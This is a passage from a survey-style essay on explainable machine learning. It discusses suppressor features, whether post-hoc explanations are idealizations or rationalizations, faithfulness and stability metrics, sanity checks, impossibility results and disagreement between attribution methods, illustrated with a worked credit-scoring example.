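- **Checking a model.** An expert who sees that an apparently irrelevant feature is important may reject a good model. Similarly, a large weight on sex or race does not show that the model favors one group, because the model may be removing the effect of that attribute from another feature.
- **Scientific discovery.** A highlighted feature may have no connection to the outcome, so researchers cannot treat it as a finding.
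- **Choosing interventions.** Changing a feature may change the model's output without changing the outcome. If someone edits the sick man's x2 from 3 to 5 in the file, the output becomes −1 and the model calls him healthy, but he is still sick.

They argue that for all these purposes, a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This is too strict for some other purposes. As they acknowledge, a developer who wants to remove unused features needs to know which ones the model uses, including x2. A loan applicant who wants to be approved also needs to know what would change the model's output. Whether the same change would make the applicant less likely to default is a separate question, and the one that matters to the lender.

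One partial remedy, called Pattern, replaces each feature's weight with the feature's covariance with the model's output, a measure of how the two vary together. In the example, the output is z, so x2 gets zero because n and z are independent, while x1 gets a positive value. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended this idea to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. On a benchmark, their method gave less false credit to suppressors than other methods did.

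But looking at features one at a time can miss real effects. Suppose two fair coins each score +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the scores. Neither coin alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe therefore keep the combinations of features that Shapley values use, but calculate what would happen if someone intervened to set the other features instead of observing them. In the diabetes example, this gives breakfast an importance of zero. However, the method requires knowledge of what causes what, which generally cannot be determined from the data alone.

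### The rationalization objection

The suppressor problem arises even when an explanation matches the model perfectly. Many post-hoc explanations do not, and some critics think that this makes them mere rationalizations, like the reasons a person invents after acting. Fleisher reconstructs the argument from three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation consists of a separate model that does not compute the same function as the original.
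2. The separate model is not perfectly faithful to the original.
3. If an explanation has both of these features, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion is that post-hoc explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

LIME fits the first premise well, since it uses a short weighted sum to explain what may be a huge neural network. Rudin supports the second by arguing that an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model, so nobody would need the original. If a model is too complicated to read, then any readable substitute must be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that an explainer that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them.

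The loan model from earlier makes this concrete, because its 4-point penalty applies only when a short credit history and high card utilization occur together. Suppose an explainer approximates the model with a plain sum, giving equal weight to all 16 combinations of the four factors. The best fit is:

score = reference score − 1 + 2 × history + 2 × utilization + 3 × delinquency + 2.5 × inquiries

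This sum gives the same decision as the model for 12 of the 16 combinations. For the declined applicant with all four factors, it predicts that lower utilization would bring the score to 6.5 points above the reference, which is still over the cutoff of 6. In the real model, the score would be 5.5, and the applicant would get the loan.

Matching the model's decisions also does not make an explanation trustworthy. Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but does not use race. Because both inputs are correlated with race in the data, an explainer could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule would summarize the pattern in the predictions reasonably well but misstate how the model makes them.

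The objection does not apply to every post-hoc explanation. The statement that lower utilization would have led to approval is exactly true, because it comes from running the loan model itself on a changed file, without a second model. Rudin's argument shows that a readable explainer cannot replace an unreadable model everywhere, but an explanation of one decision does not need to replace the model. Such an explanation can still mislead by what it leaves out. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that counterfactual methods must select a few possible changes from many, so they too involve judgments about relevance.

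### The idealization reply

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules do not interact. They do, but in many conditions this hardly affects the result, and a student who learns the law understands gases better. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealization. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already argued that understanding an AI model does not require wholly true explanations.

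Fleisher thinks LIME's simple sums can work in the same way, because they are easy to follow, show which features make little difference, and focus on the patterns that the recipient cares about. He admits that a model can also be simple because it is mistaken, so simplicity is only weak evidence of a good idealization.

The loan case supports him if the explainer concentrates on files close to the applicant's. Suppose it fits its sum only to the applicant's own file and the four files that differ from it in a single factor. The result is:

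score = reference score − 4 + 4 × history + 4 × utilization + 3 × delinquency + 2.5 × inquiries

This sum is still wrong about how the model works, because it implies that fixing both history and utilization would remove 8 points, when the true figure is 4. But it gives the correct score for all five files and shows correctly that lower utilization would be enough for the applicant. In this small example it also reproduces all 16 decisions, so Rudin could reply that the lender should use the sum instead of the model. That reply would not work for a model whose decisions no short sum can reproduce.

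Jacovi and Goldberg reach a compatible conclusion. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, and want to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks or kinds of input. Such measurements would also weaken Rudin's point about the 10% of cases where an explanation is wrong, if users could learn where the errors are.

### Where the reply stops working

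On the view of idealization that Sullivan applies, a model may distort only things that make no difference to the result. The gas law meets this condition when it ignores the forces between molecules in a gas at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan contrasts it with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, in which a simplification did change the result. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later removed.

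Sullivan proposes testing this by removing the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model still makes the same decision. The loan notice that listed only "past delinquency" and "recent credit inquiries" fails this test because it left out the applicant's utilization. Changing utilization to the reference value changes the decision from denial to approval.

Fleisher could answer that some good scientific models leave out things that matter. Biologists use a model that has an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. Both assumptions are badly wrong, but they help isolate the long-term benefit of returning favors. This is a fair reply to the strict version of the test, but it works only because the biologists are not asking about population size or reproduction. An applicant who wants to know how to get approved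 is asking about what the notice omits.

Whether an explanation is trustworthy also depends on its audience. Physicists know that the gas law is an idealization and roughly when it is inaccurate. Someone who receives a loan notice usually doesn't know either of these things about the explanation in it, and Sullivan argues that even a mathematically successful idealization fails if it misleads its users. A developer could safely use the sum that is accurate only near the applicant's file, but the applicant would also need to know that its effects do not add up when history and utilization both change.

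For Rudin's race example, we need to check instead whether race causes the model's predictions. On the account of causation that Fleisher adopts, a cause is something that changes the outcome when it alone changes. Changing the person's race in the file, while leaving age and criminal history alone, would not change the prediction, so the race rule is not a good idealization of this model. The rule might still predict the model's outputs well, which is one of the standards by which Fleisher says we should judge explanation models, as we judge scientific ones. Researchers can test this more easily than biologists can test their models, because they can run a model on as many altered inputs as they like, while biologists cannot rerun the evolution of bats.

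Fleisher limits the reply in two ways. He accepts that explanation methods often disagree, so successful uses may be rare for now. He also holds that the reasons given to someone to justify a decision must be true. If a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low when something else determined the decision, it has not respected the applicant's right to an explanation, even if the simplification might help a developer.

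Even a successful defense of idealization would not help the clinician. Sullivan distinguishes how well an explanation represents a model from how well the model represents the world, and Fleisher's reply is about the first. To find out whether sex is related to the disease, the clinician needs to compare how common the disease is among men and women. Even a perfect explanation of x1 − x2 would not provide that comparison.

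## Faithfulness: whether an explanation matches the model

Fleisher's defense of simplified explanations works only if someone can tell how far an explanation departs from its model. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure this, but the measures can give conflicting results even for a model as simple as the four-factor loan formula.

### Why there is usually no answer key

A lender can check its model's predictions by waiting to see who defaults, but no later event shows whether an explanation was faithful. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on Grad-CAM-style heatmaps, gives the example of a bird species that appears in the data only in front of trees. The model may recognize the species partly by the trees. If it does, grading heatmaps by how well they cover an outline of the bird in each picture would give the best grade to one that misrepresents the model.

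*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the correct answer as the features that influence the model's prediction, including any that the model should not be using. In the pictures of the bird, these may include the trees.

Being able to read the model does not settle which explanation is correct either. Anyone can read the loan formula, but it does not determine whether the short credit history deserves 2 points, which is its Shapley value, or 4, which is how much the score would fall if only the history changed. Haufe and colleagues blame this on the way researchers design explanation methods. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, never defined which features should be highlighted, so importance came to mean whatever the algorithm computed.

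Because there is no answer key, most tests rely on experiments. The tester runs the model on the original input, changes some features, runs the model again, and compares the change in the score with the change the explanation implies. If a heatmap marks a dog's ears as decisive, covering the ears should lower the "dog" score more than covering the grass. Many versions of this test exist. In a 2026 review cited by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 measures of explanation quality and described faithfulness as the foundation of the whole evaluation.

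### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Shanklin and colleagues use three of these measures to show how much the choice matters. In the formulas below, x is the original input and s(x) is the model's score for it. A higher score means more support for the output being explained.

The first measure, infidelity, comes from Yeh and colleagues (2019) and applies to feature attributions. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a change to the input:

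infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ · I is the sum of each attribution multiplied by the change in its feature, which is the drop in score that the attributions predict. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is a perfect result.

The other two measures come from DeYoung and colleagues (2020), who designed them for explanations that pick out words in a text. They apply to any selected set of features R:

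sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

If the features in R are enough to support the output, the score should stay high when only they are kept, so lower sufficiency values are better. If the output depends on R, removing those features should lower the score a lot, so higher comprehensiveness values are better.

The declined loan applicant scored 9.5 points above the reference applicant. Here, removing a factor means switching it to the reference applicant's value. Consider two explanations that each give two reasons:

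| Reasons given | Drop when both are removed (higher is better) | Drop when only these two are kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency and recent inquiries | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 |
| High utilization and past delinquency | 4 + 3 = 7 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 |

The second pair is better on comprehensiveness and the first is better on sufficiency because utilization and credit history interact. Removing the second pair removes utilization, which eliminates the whole 4-point joint penalty. But high utilization adds nothing without a short history, so when the tester keeps only the second pair, only the 3 points for the delinquency remain.

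DeYoung and colleagues used the probability of the predicted class as the score, while the loan model uses log-odds. Converting the loan scores to probabilities would change the sizes of the drops but not the rankings, because the probability of default always rises with the log-odds.

The result changes again when the test uses the lender's decision instead of the score. The cutoff is 6 points above the reference. Removing either pair brings the applicant below the cutoff, so the two explanations tie on comprehensiveness. They also tie on sufficiency, because neither pair alone is enough for a denial. The applicant is 5.5 points above the reference with only the first pair and 3 points above it with only the second.

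Shanklin and colleagues also construct a small model in which all three measures disagree. It has four features, each present or absent, and adding a feature never lowers the score. They compare three sets of attributions for the same output, and each set ranks first on a different measure. Such reversals can therefore occur even when a model does not behave erratically.

### Three choices in every measure

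Shanklin and colleagues describe each measure as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of the eight are:

| Measure | Altered inputs | Good response | How to combine results |
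|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the drop in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, switched to reference values | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected features removed | The score drops a lot | One comparison |
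| Region perturbation | The top-ranked parts of an image replaced, with more replaced at each step | The score drops quickly | Average over the steps |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |

Changing only the first choice can reverse a ranking. The loan applicant's Shapley values are 2 for history, 2 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. The drops from changing each factor alone are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, respectively. The table gives the infidelity of both lists when the tester switches one, two or three factors at a time and weights all combinations of the same size equally.

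| Factors switched together | Shapley values | Single-factor drops |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 |
| Two | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Three | 2 | 8 |

When one factor changes at a time, the single-factor drops have no error, by definition. The Shapley values underestimate the effects of history and utilization by 2 points each, which gives an average squared error of (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. When three factors change, half of the combinations include both history and utilization. For those combinations, the single-factor drops predict a fall of 8 points from a joint penalty of 4, while the Shapley values correctly predict 4. Readers of an "infidelity" score therefore need to know how many factors the tester changed at a time.

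The framework covers tests that change the inputs to a fixed model, but not tests such as ROAR, which remove the supposedly important features from the data and then train a new model.

### One requirement with parts left open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single but incomplete requirement. An explanation can only be accurate or inaccurate if it makes a definite claim about the model, and the usual forms of explanation do not. The reasons "past delinquency and recent inquiries" could mean that the denial depended on those factors, or that those factors were enough to cause it. A list of attributions could be a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking of the features, or just a way of choosing the top few. Requiring accuracy does not settle which meaning the reader should take, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

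Shanklin and colleagues reject two other interpretations of the disagreement. The first is that researchers have different ideas of what faithfulness is, much as people have different ideas of fairness. Some might require an explanation to describe the computation inside the model, while others might require only that removing the named features lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the measures they studied all share one standard, since each is based on the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

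On the other reading, the measures all estimate a single agreed quantity imperfectly, so their disagreements are errors that better methods would reduce. Those who reject this reading reply that the measures define different quantities, and the loan example supports them. Every number in it is exact, so there is no error to reduce, yet the two pairs of reasons still come out in opposite orders.

Shanklin and colleagues' reply to the first reading is less convincing, because their framework admits only measures that use the model's scores. Anyone who thinks faithfulness concerns the internal computation would want a test that the framework excludes. Two networks can produce identical outputs by different computations, and none of the eight measures could show which network an explanation described. However, Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of measures and explanations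 they studied, and their argument is persuasive within those limits.

The tester should decide what the explanation is for before choosing a measure. An applicant who wants to be approved next time needs reasons whose removal would lower the score, so comprehensiveness fits better than sufficiency. Sufficiency suits someone who wants to know whether the stated reasons would justify the denial on their own. Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to credit notices and find that the setting justifies some choices but leaves others open.

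### Inputs that become unrealistic

Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Covering a dog's head with a black square removes the head from the photograph but also adds a square. Changing one entry in a real credit file could create an applicant with a two-year credit history and a fifteen-year-old account. If the model's score changes, the tester cannot tell whether the feature was important or the model was reacting to an unusual input.

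Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, looked for this problem using decision trees, whose reasoning can be inspected. They trained one tree on 50,000 pictures of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar pictures with textured backgrounds. Blacking out part of a picture looks natural in the first set but leaves an obvious hole in the second. Their explanation of each prediction listed the pixels the tree had checked, weighted by a standard measure of how useful each check was. They regarded these explanations as perfectly faithful, so they expected a good measure of faithfulness to give each one a perfect score.

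| Measure | Perfect score, according to the researchers | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

They concluded that none of the four measures was reliable enough for practical use. Three of the measures did much worse on textured backgrounds, which suggests that unrealistic inputs are a serious problem. The imperfect scores on black backgrounds are weaker evidence, because the pixels on the list are the ones the tree checked, but their weights need not match how much the output changes when someone blacks them out. An explanation can therefore be right about which pixels the tree used and still correctly receive a poor infidelity score.

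Removing parts of a picture also reveals little about why a classifier put it in a "none of the above" category, because covering more of the picture will usually leave it there. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that this makes measures based on removal especially doubtful in medicine, where many tasks have only two or a few categories.

### Randomization checks

Another approach is to alter the model instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such checks at a time when people often chose saliency methods for their visual appeal.

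- **Randomizing the model.** The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compares the saliency maps before and after.
- **Randomizing the labels.** The tester shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network on them. It can memorize the shuffled labels, but does no better than guessing on new pictures. The tester then compares its maps with those of a properly trained network.

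In both cases, a map that reflects what the network learned should change substantially. If a heatmap for a CT scan stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It also uses gradients, but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps barely changed even when the whole network was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, as the watermark heatmaps of Clark and colleagues did in 2026.

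Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. After several stages of randomization, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. Someone who looked only at the outline could have thought that little had changed.

Some researchers then began to keep or discard methods based on these checks alone. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

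Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two deeper faults in the check that randomizes the model. First, a method does well on the check when its maps before and after randomization have little in common. Two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would do extremely well.

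Second, randomizing the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake's surface, it cannot affect the output whatever the top layers do, so a faithful map should leave it unmarked both before and after randomization. The output can also stay similar in networks with connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores.

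They also compared the randomization check with a removal test, in which they blurred parts of each picture in the order given by its map. Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the removal test, the reverse of its result on the randomization check. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, though it does not prove that Guided Backpropagation is faithful, because the removal test has weaknesses of its own. The checks are still useful in a more limited way, because a developer cannot learn what a network has learned from a map that is the same for the trained network and a completely random one.

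### Impossibility results

Mathematical proofs show that some attribution methods cannot guarantee reliable answers to certain questions, however carefully people use them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

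Suppose a user wants to know whether increasing a feature slightly would raise or lower the model's output, and has only the attributions to go on. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right when the output rises, and sensitivity the chance of being right when it falls, each for the least favorable model of that kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So the two chances add up to at most 1, which is no better than guessing. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0.

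An invented example with one feature shows why. Two lenders score applicants only on card utilization. The reference applicant uses 30% of the card limit and scores 0 with both lenders, while the declined applicant uses 80% and scores 2 with both. With only one feature, a complete method must assign it the whole gap, so its attribution is 2 in both models. But the models could behave differently in between:

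- In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 at 30% utilization to 2 at 80%.
- In model B, the score rises from 0 at 30% to 3 at 60%, then falls steadily to 2 at 80%.

If the applicant reduces utilization from 80% to 70%, the score falls by 0.4 in model A and rises by 0.5 in model B. A reader can't tell from the attribution which will happen, because it compares the applicant with a distant reference and contains no information about the path between them.

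The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to include shapes like these, and neural networks easily meet that requirement. It also requires some baseline inputs to lie outside the region the user is asking about. It does not apply if the model is known to be linear, and plain gradients can reliably answer questions about small enough changes.

The theorem concerns the least favorable models, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but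 every method was close to random guessing on images.

These results count against using Shapley values to predict how changing a feature would change the output, as the loan applicant did in an earlier example. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made the same mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A feature can have an attribution of zero even though changing it would change the output.

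They propose instead testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing a specific question can take very little computation. For example, one run of the loan model shows whether lower utilization would lead to approval.

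*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the software Lean has checked the proof. The limit applies to features that carry overlapping information, such as the number of missed payments and the number of late fees. Two equally accurate models might rely mainly on different ones. A faithful ranking would put missed payments first for one model and late fees first for the other, but a stable ranking would be the same for both. No ranking can be both faithful and stable if it must also put every pair of features in order. One way to avoid this conflict is to report such features as tied.

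### Tests against known answers

Researchers can also test explanations on artificial data in which they have planted a known clue to the label. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing explanations of time series, adds a distinctive pattern to a background signal and records its position. If nothing else in the data could reveal the label, an accurate model probably relies on the pattern, so a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

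In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025) caution that such benchmarks can reveal incorrect methods but cannot confirm that a method is correct. A method that highlights anything conspicuous, like those in the watermark study by Clark and colleagues, would pass a test in which the conspicuous feature is also the right answer.

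The 2026 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as wings, beaks and tails. It takes the correct importance of each part to be the drop in the model's score when that part is removed. Removing a wing reveals the background behind it, and the training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble those the model was trained on.

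The researchers converted the birds to black silhouettes, then turned the outlines into time series. They also made a tabular dataset with three features, where a feature's correct importance was the drop in output when that feature decreased by one hundredth of its range. They tested nine explanation methods and rescaled the results so that an overlap of 1 meant perfect agreement with the answer key. The table shows five of the methods, with a dash where the researchers did not run a method. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and RISE covers random parts of the input and records the effect.

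| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

No method came close to the answer key on all the data it was tested on. On silhouettes, LIME separated the bird from the background very well, but it had the lowest overlap because it failed to identify which parts of the bird mattered. KernelSHAP's near-zero result on time series may be partly due to its settings, since it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature and used a simplified set of reference inputs.

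The 0.98 for plain gradients is less impressive than it looks, because a gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, and the table's answer key measured almost the same thing. The other methods may have scored lower because they measure something different. In the loan example, an answer key made by removing one factor at a time would be 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. Under the same scoring, the applicant's Shapley values would have an overlap of only 0.83 with this key, even though they are exact.

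## Stability and agreement between explanation methods

When no test can settle whether an explanation matches its model, people often compare explanations with one another instead. They can ask three questions:

- Does one method give similar explanations for similar inputs?
- Does it give the same explanation for the same input when someone reruns or reconfigures it?
- Do different methods give the same explanation of the same output?

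Similar inputs and reruns are matters of stability. Agreement is separate, because two methods can each be perfectly stable and still contradict each other.

### Similar inputs

One measure of stability is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, for 0 < ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

E(x) is the explanation for input x, δ is a change to the input, ε is the largest change the tester allows, and the double bars denote the size of a change. Lower values mean more stability. A related measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation within a given distance of the input, without the division.

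Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.1 for each percentage point of card utilization up to 70%, and by 0.3 for each point above that. The explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the score rises. It is 0.1 at 69.9% utilization and 0.3 at 70.1%. The explanation and the input both change by 0.2, so the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is 1. Between 69.99% and 70.01% the ratio is 10, and it grows without limit as the two points approach 70% from opposite sides, although the score barely changes.

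Many neural networks consist of straight pieces joined at corners like this one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attacks that exploit the corners to alter a saliency map almost at will, with a change to the image that is nearly invisible and hardly affects the prediction. One remedy is to average the gradient over slightly altered inputs. At 70% utilization this gives about 0.2, a fair summary of small changes in both directions. Sarpong and Commey also report that such smoothing often reduces infidelity, so greater stability doesn't always make an explanation less faithful.

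Stability alone is worth little, though. Software that prints "insufficient income" for every applicant has an L of zero.

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or added noise to about 70,000 images. Because an explanation should also change when the output does, they compared explanations only when the predicted class stayed the same. Their score averages three comparisons of the explanation maps from before and after the alteration: spatial similarity, the ranking of pixels, and the overlap between the 100 most important values. Identical maps score 1.

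| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to its coarse maps, which start as a grid of about 7 by 7 cells, so small disturbances average out. The scoring probably helps it too. If rotating a picture moves a dog's ears, the highlight in a faithful map should move with them, but the score compares maps position by position and counts that movement as instability, which penalizes a blurry map less. On CIFAR-10 and COCO, fewer than 1% of pairs kept their predicted class after shifting, brightening or compression, because the researchers had not retrained their models for those pictures.

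### Reruns and new settings

Because LIME alters the input at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Taking more samples reduces this problem. The results of methods without randomness still depend on their settings, especially the reference input. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which switching between two common reference inputs changed the sign of most features' contributions under Integrated Gradients, even though the model and the input being explained stayed the same.

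In the loan model, a reasonable change of reference can alter the reasons on a notice. The declined applicant's Shapley values were 2 for history, 2 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with an approved customer who also has a short credit history but otherwise matches the original reference. This customer has the same score as the original reference, since a short history adds nothing by itself. The value for history falls to 0, the value for utilization rises to 4, and the other two stay the same. The top two reasons therefore change from delinquency and inquiries to utilization and delinquency.

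*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages the values over several approved applicants. Giving these two references equal weight produces 1, 3, 3 and 2.5. The total is still exactly 9.5, but the paper warns that an exact total does not show that the lender chose suitable references. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the reference a fault only when researchers leave their choice unstated or present the result as the only correct one. That is reasonable for researchers, who can report the reference, but a loan applicant who reads two reasons on a notice usually can't tell that they depend on a chosen reference.

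*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) uses Kendall's W to compare SHAP rankings across 100 credit-default models trained from different random starting points. Kendall's W ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A low value could reflect differences between the models themselves, so it would not prove that SHAP is unstable.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions. Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, agreed much more than models of different types. In the loan case, the plain sum fitted near the applicant's file reproduces all 16 of the loan model's decisions. The sum's Shapley values are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so history and utilization come first. The loan model's values and the sum's are both exact, yet the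 applicant would receive entirely different reasons depending on which of these two equally good models the lender had chosen.

### Different methods on one decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measure agreement between two explanations A and B by the share of top features they have in common:

top-k agreement = (number of features in the top k of both A and B) / k

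Explanations of the loan model can disagree completely on this measure. The table compares the applicant's Shapley values, calculated with the original reference, to the drop in score when each factor alone is switched to its reference value.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop from changing this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
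| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two highest-ranked factors are delinquency and inquiries by Shapley values, but history and utilization by single-factor drops. The methods share neither of their top two factors, so top-k agreement is 0/2 = 0 at k = 2. It rises to 2/3 at k = 3 and must be 1 at k = 4, because there are only four factors. An agreement figure therefore means little unless k is reported with it.

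Both columns are correct, because the drops predict the effect of changing one feature, while the Shapley values divide the whole gap among the features. Sarpong and Commey explain that replacing one feature amounts to a Shapley calculation that considers only the case where all the other features already have the applicant's values. In that case, utilization is already high when history changes, so history gets the full 4 points.

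They conclude that disagreement is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share their assumptions. Judging by the loan model, this seems too strong. In a purely additive model the two columns would be identical, so the difference between 2 and 4 shows that history and utilization interact. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents software for comparing explanations, likewise treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. But an analyst has to know how each method works to gain this insight, and can't learn that from two conflicting lists alone.

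*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to differences in how methods handle interactions and correlated features. It divides the inputs into regions where interactions and correlations have little effect, so that the methods agree within each region. Splitting the loan applicants by credit history would do this. Among applicants with short histories, high utilization always adds 4 points, and both methods give 4, 3 and 2.5 for the remaining factors. The disadvantage is that the explanation no longer includes credit history, even though a longer history would also have led to approval.

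### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

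The researchers then applied six methods to data on defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They used enough samples that more would hardly have changed the explanations, so random variation is unlikely to account for the differences.

- **Defendants.** For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
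- **News.** Most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank.
- **Photographs.** LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top image regions. But the correlation between the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

Top-k agreement was higher than most of the other measures on the COMPAS data, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71.

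To test how people choose between conflicting explanations, the study also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third were that one explanation fit their intuition better, a criterion that favors plausible explanations over faithful ones.

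Fourteen participants had encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven resolved it with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two used measures such as faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but this is a rough estimate because it represents 12 of only 14 people. Measuring faithfulness would not always resolve a disagreement either, since Shanklin and colleagues showed that those measures conflict too. A provider could also pick the most convenient explanation.

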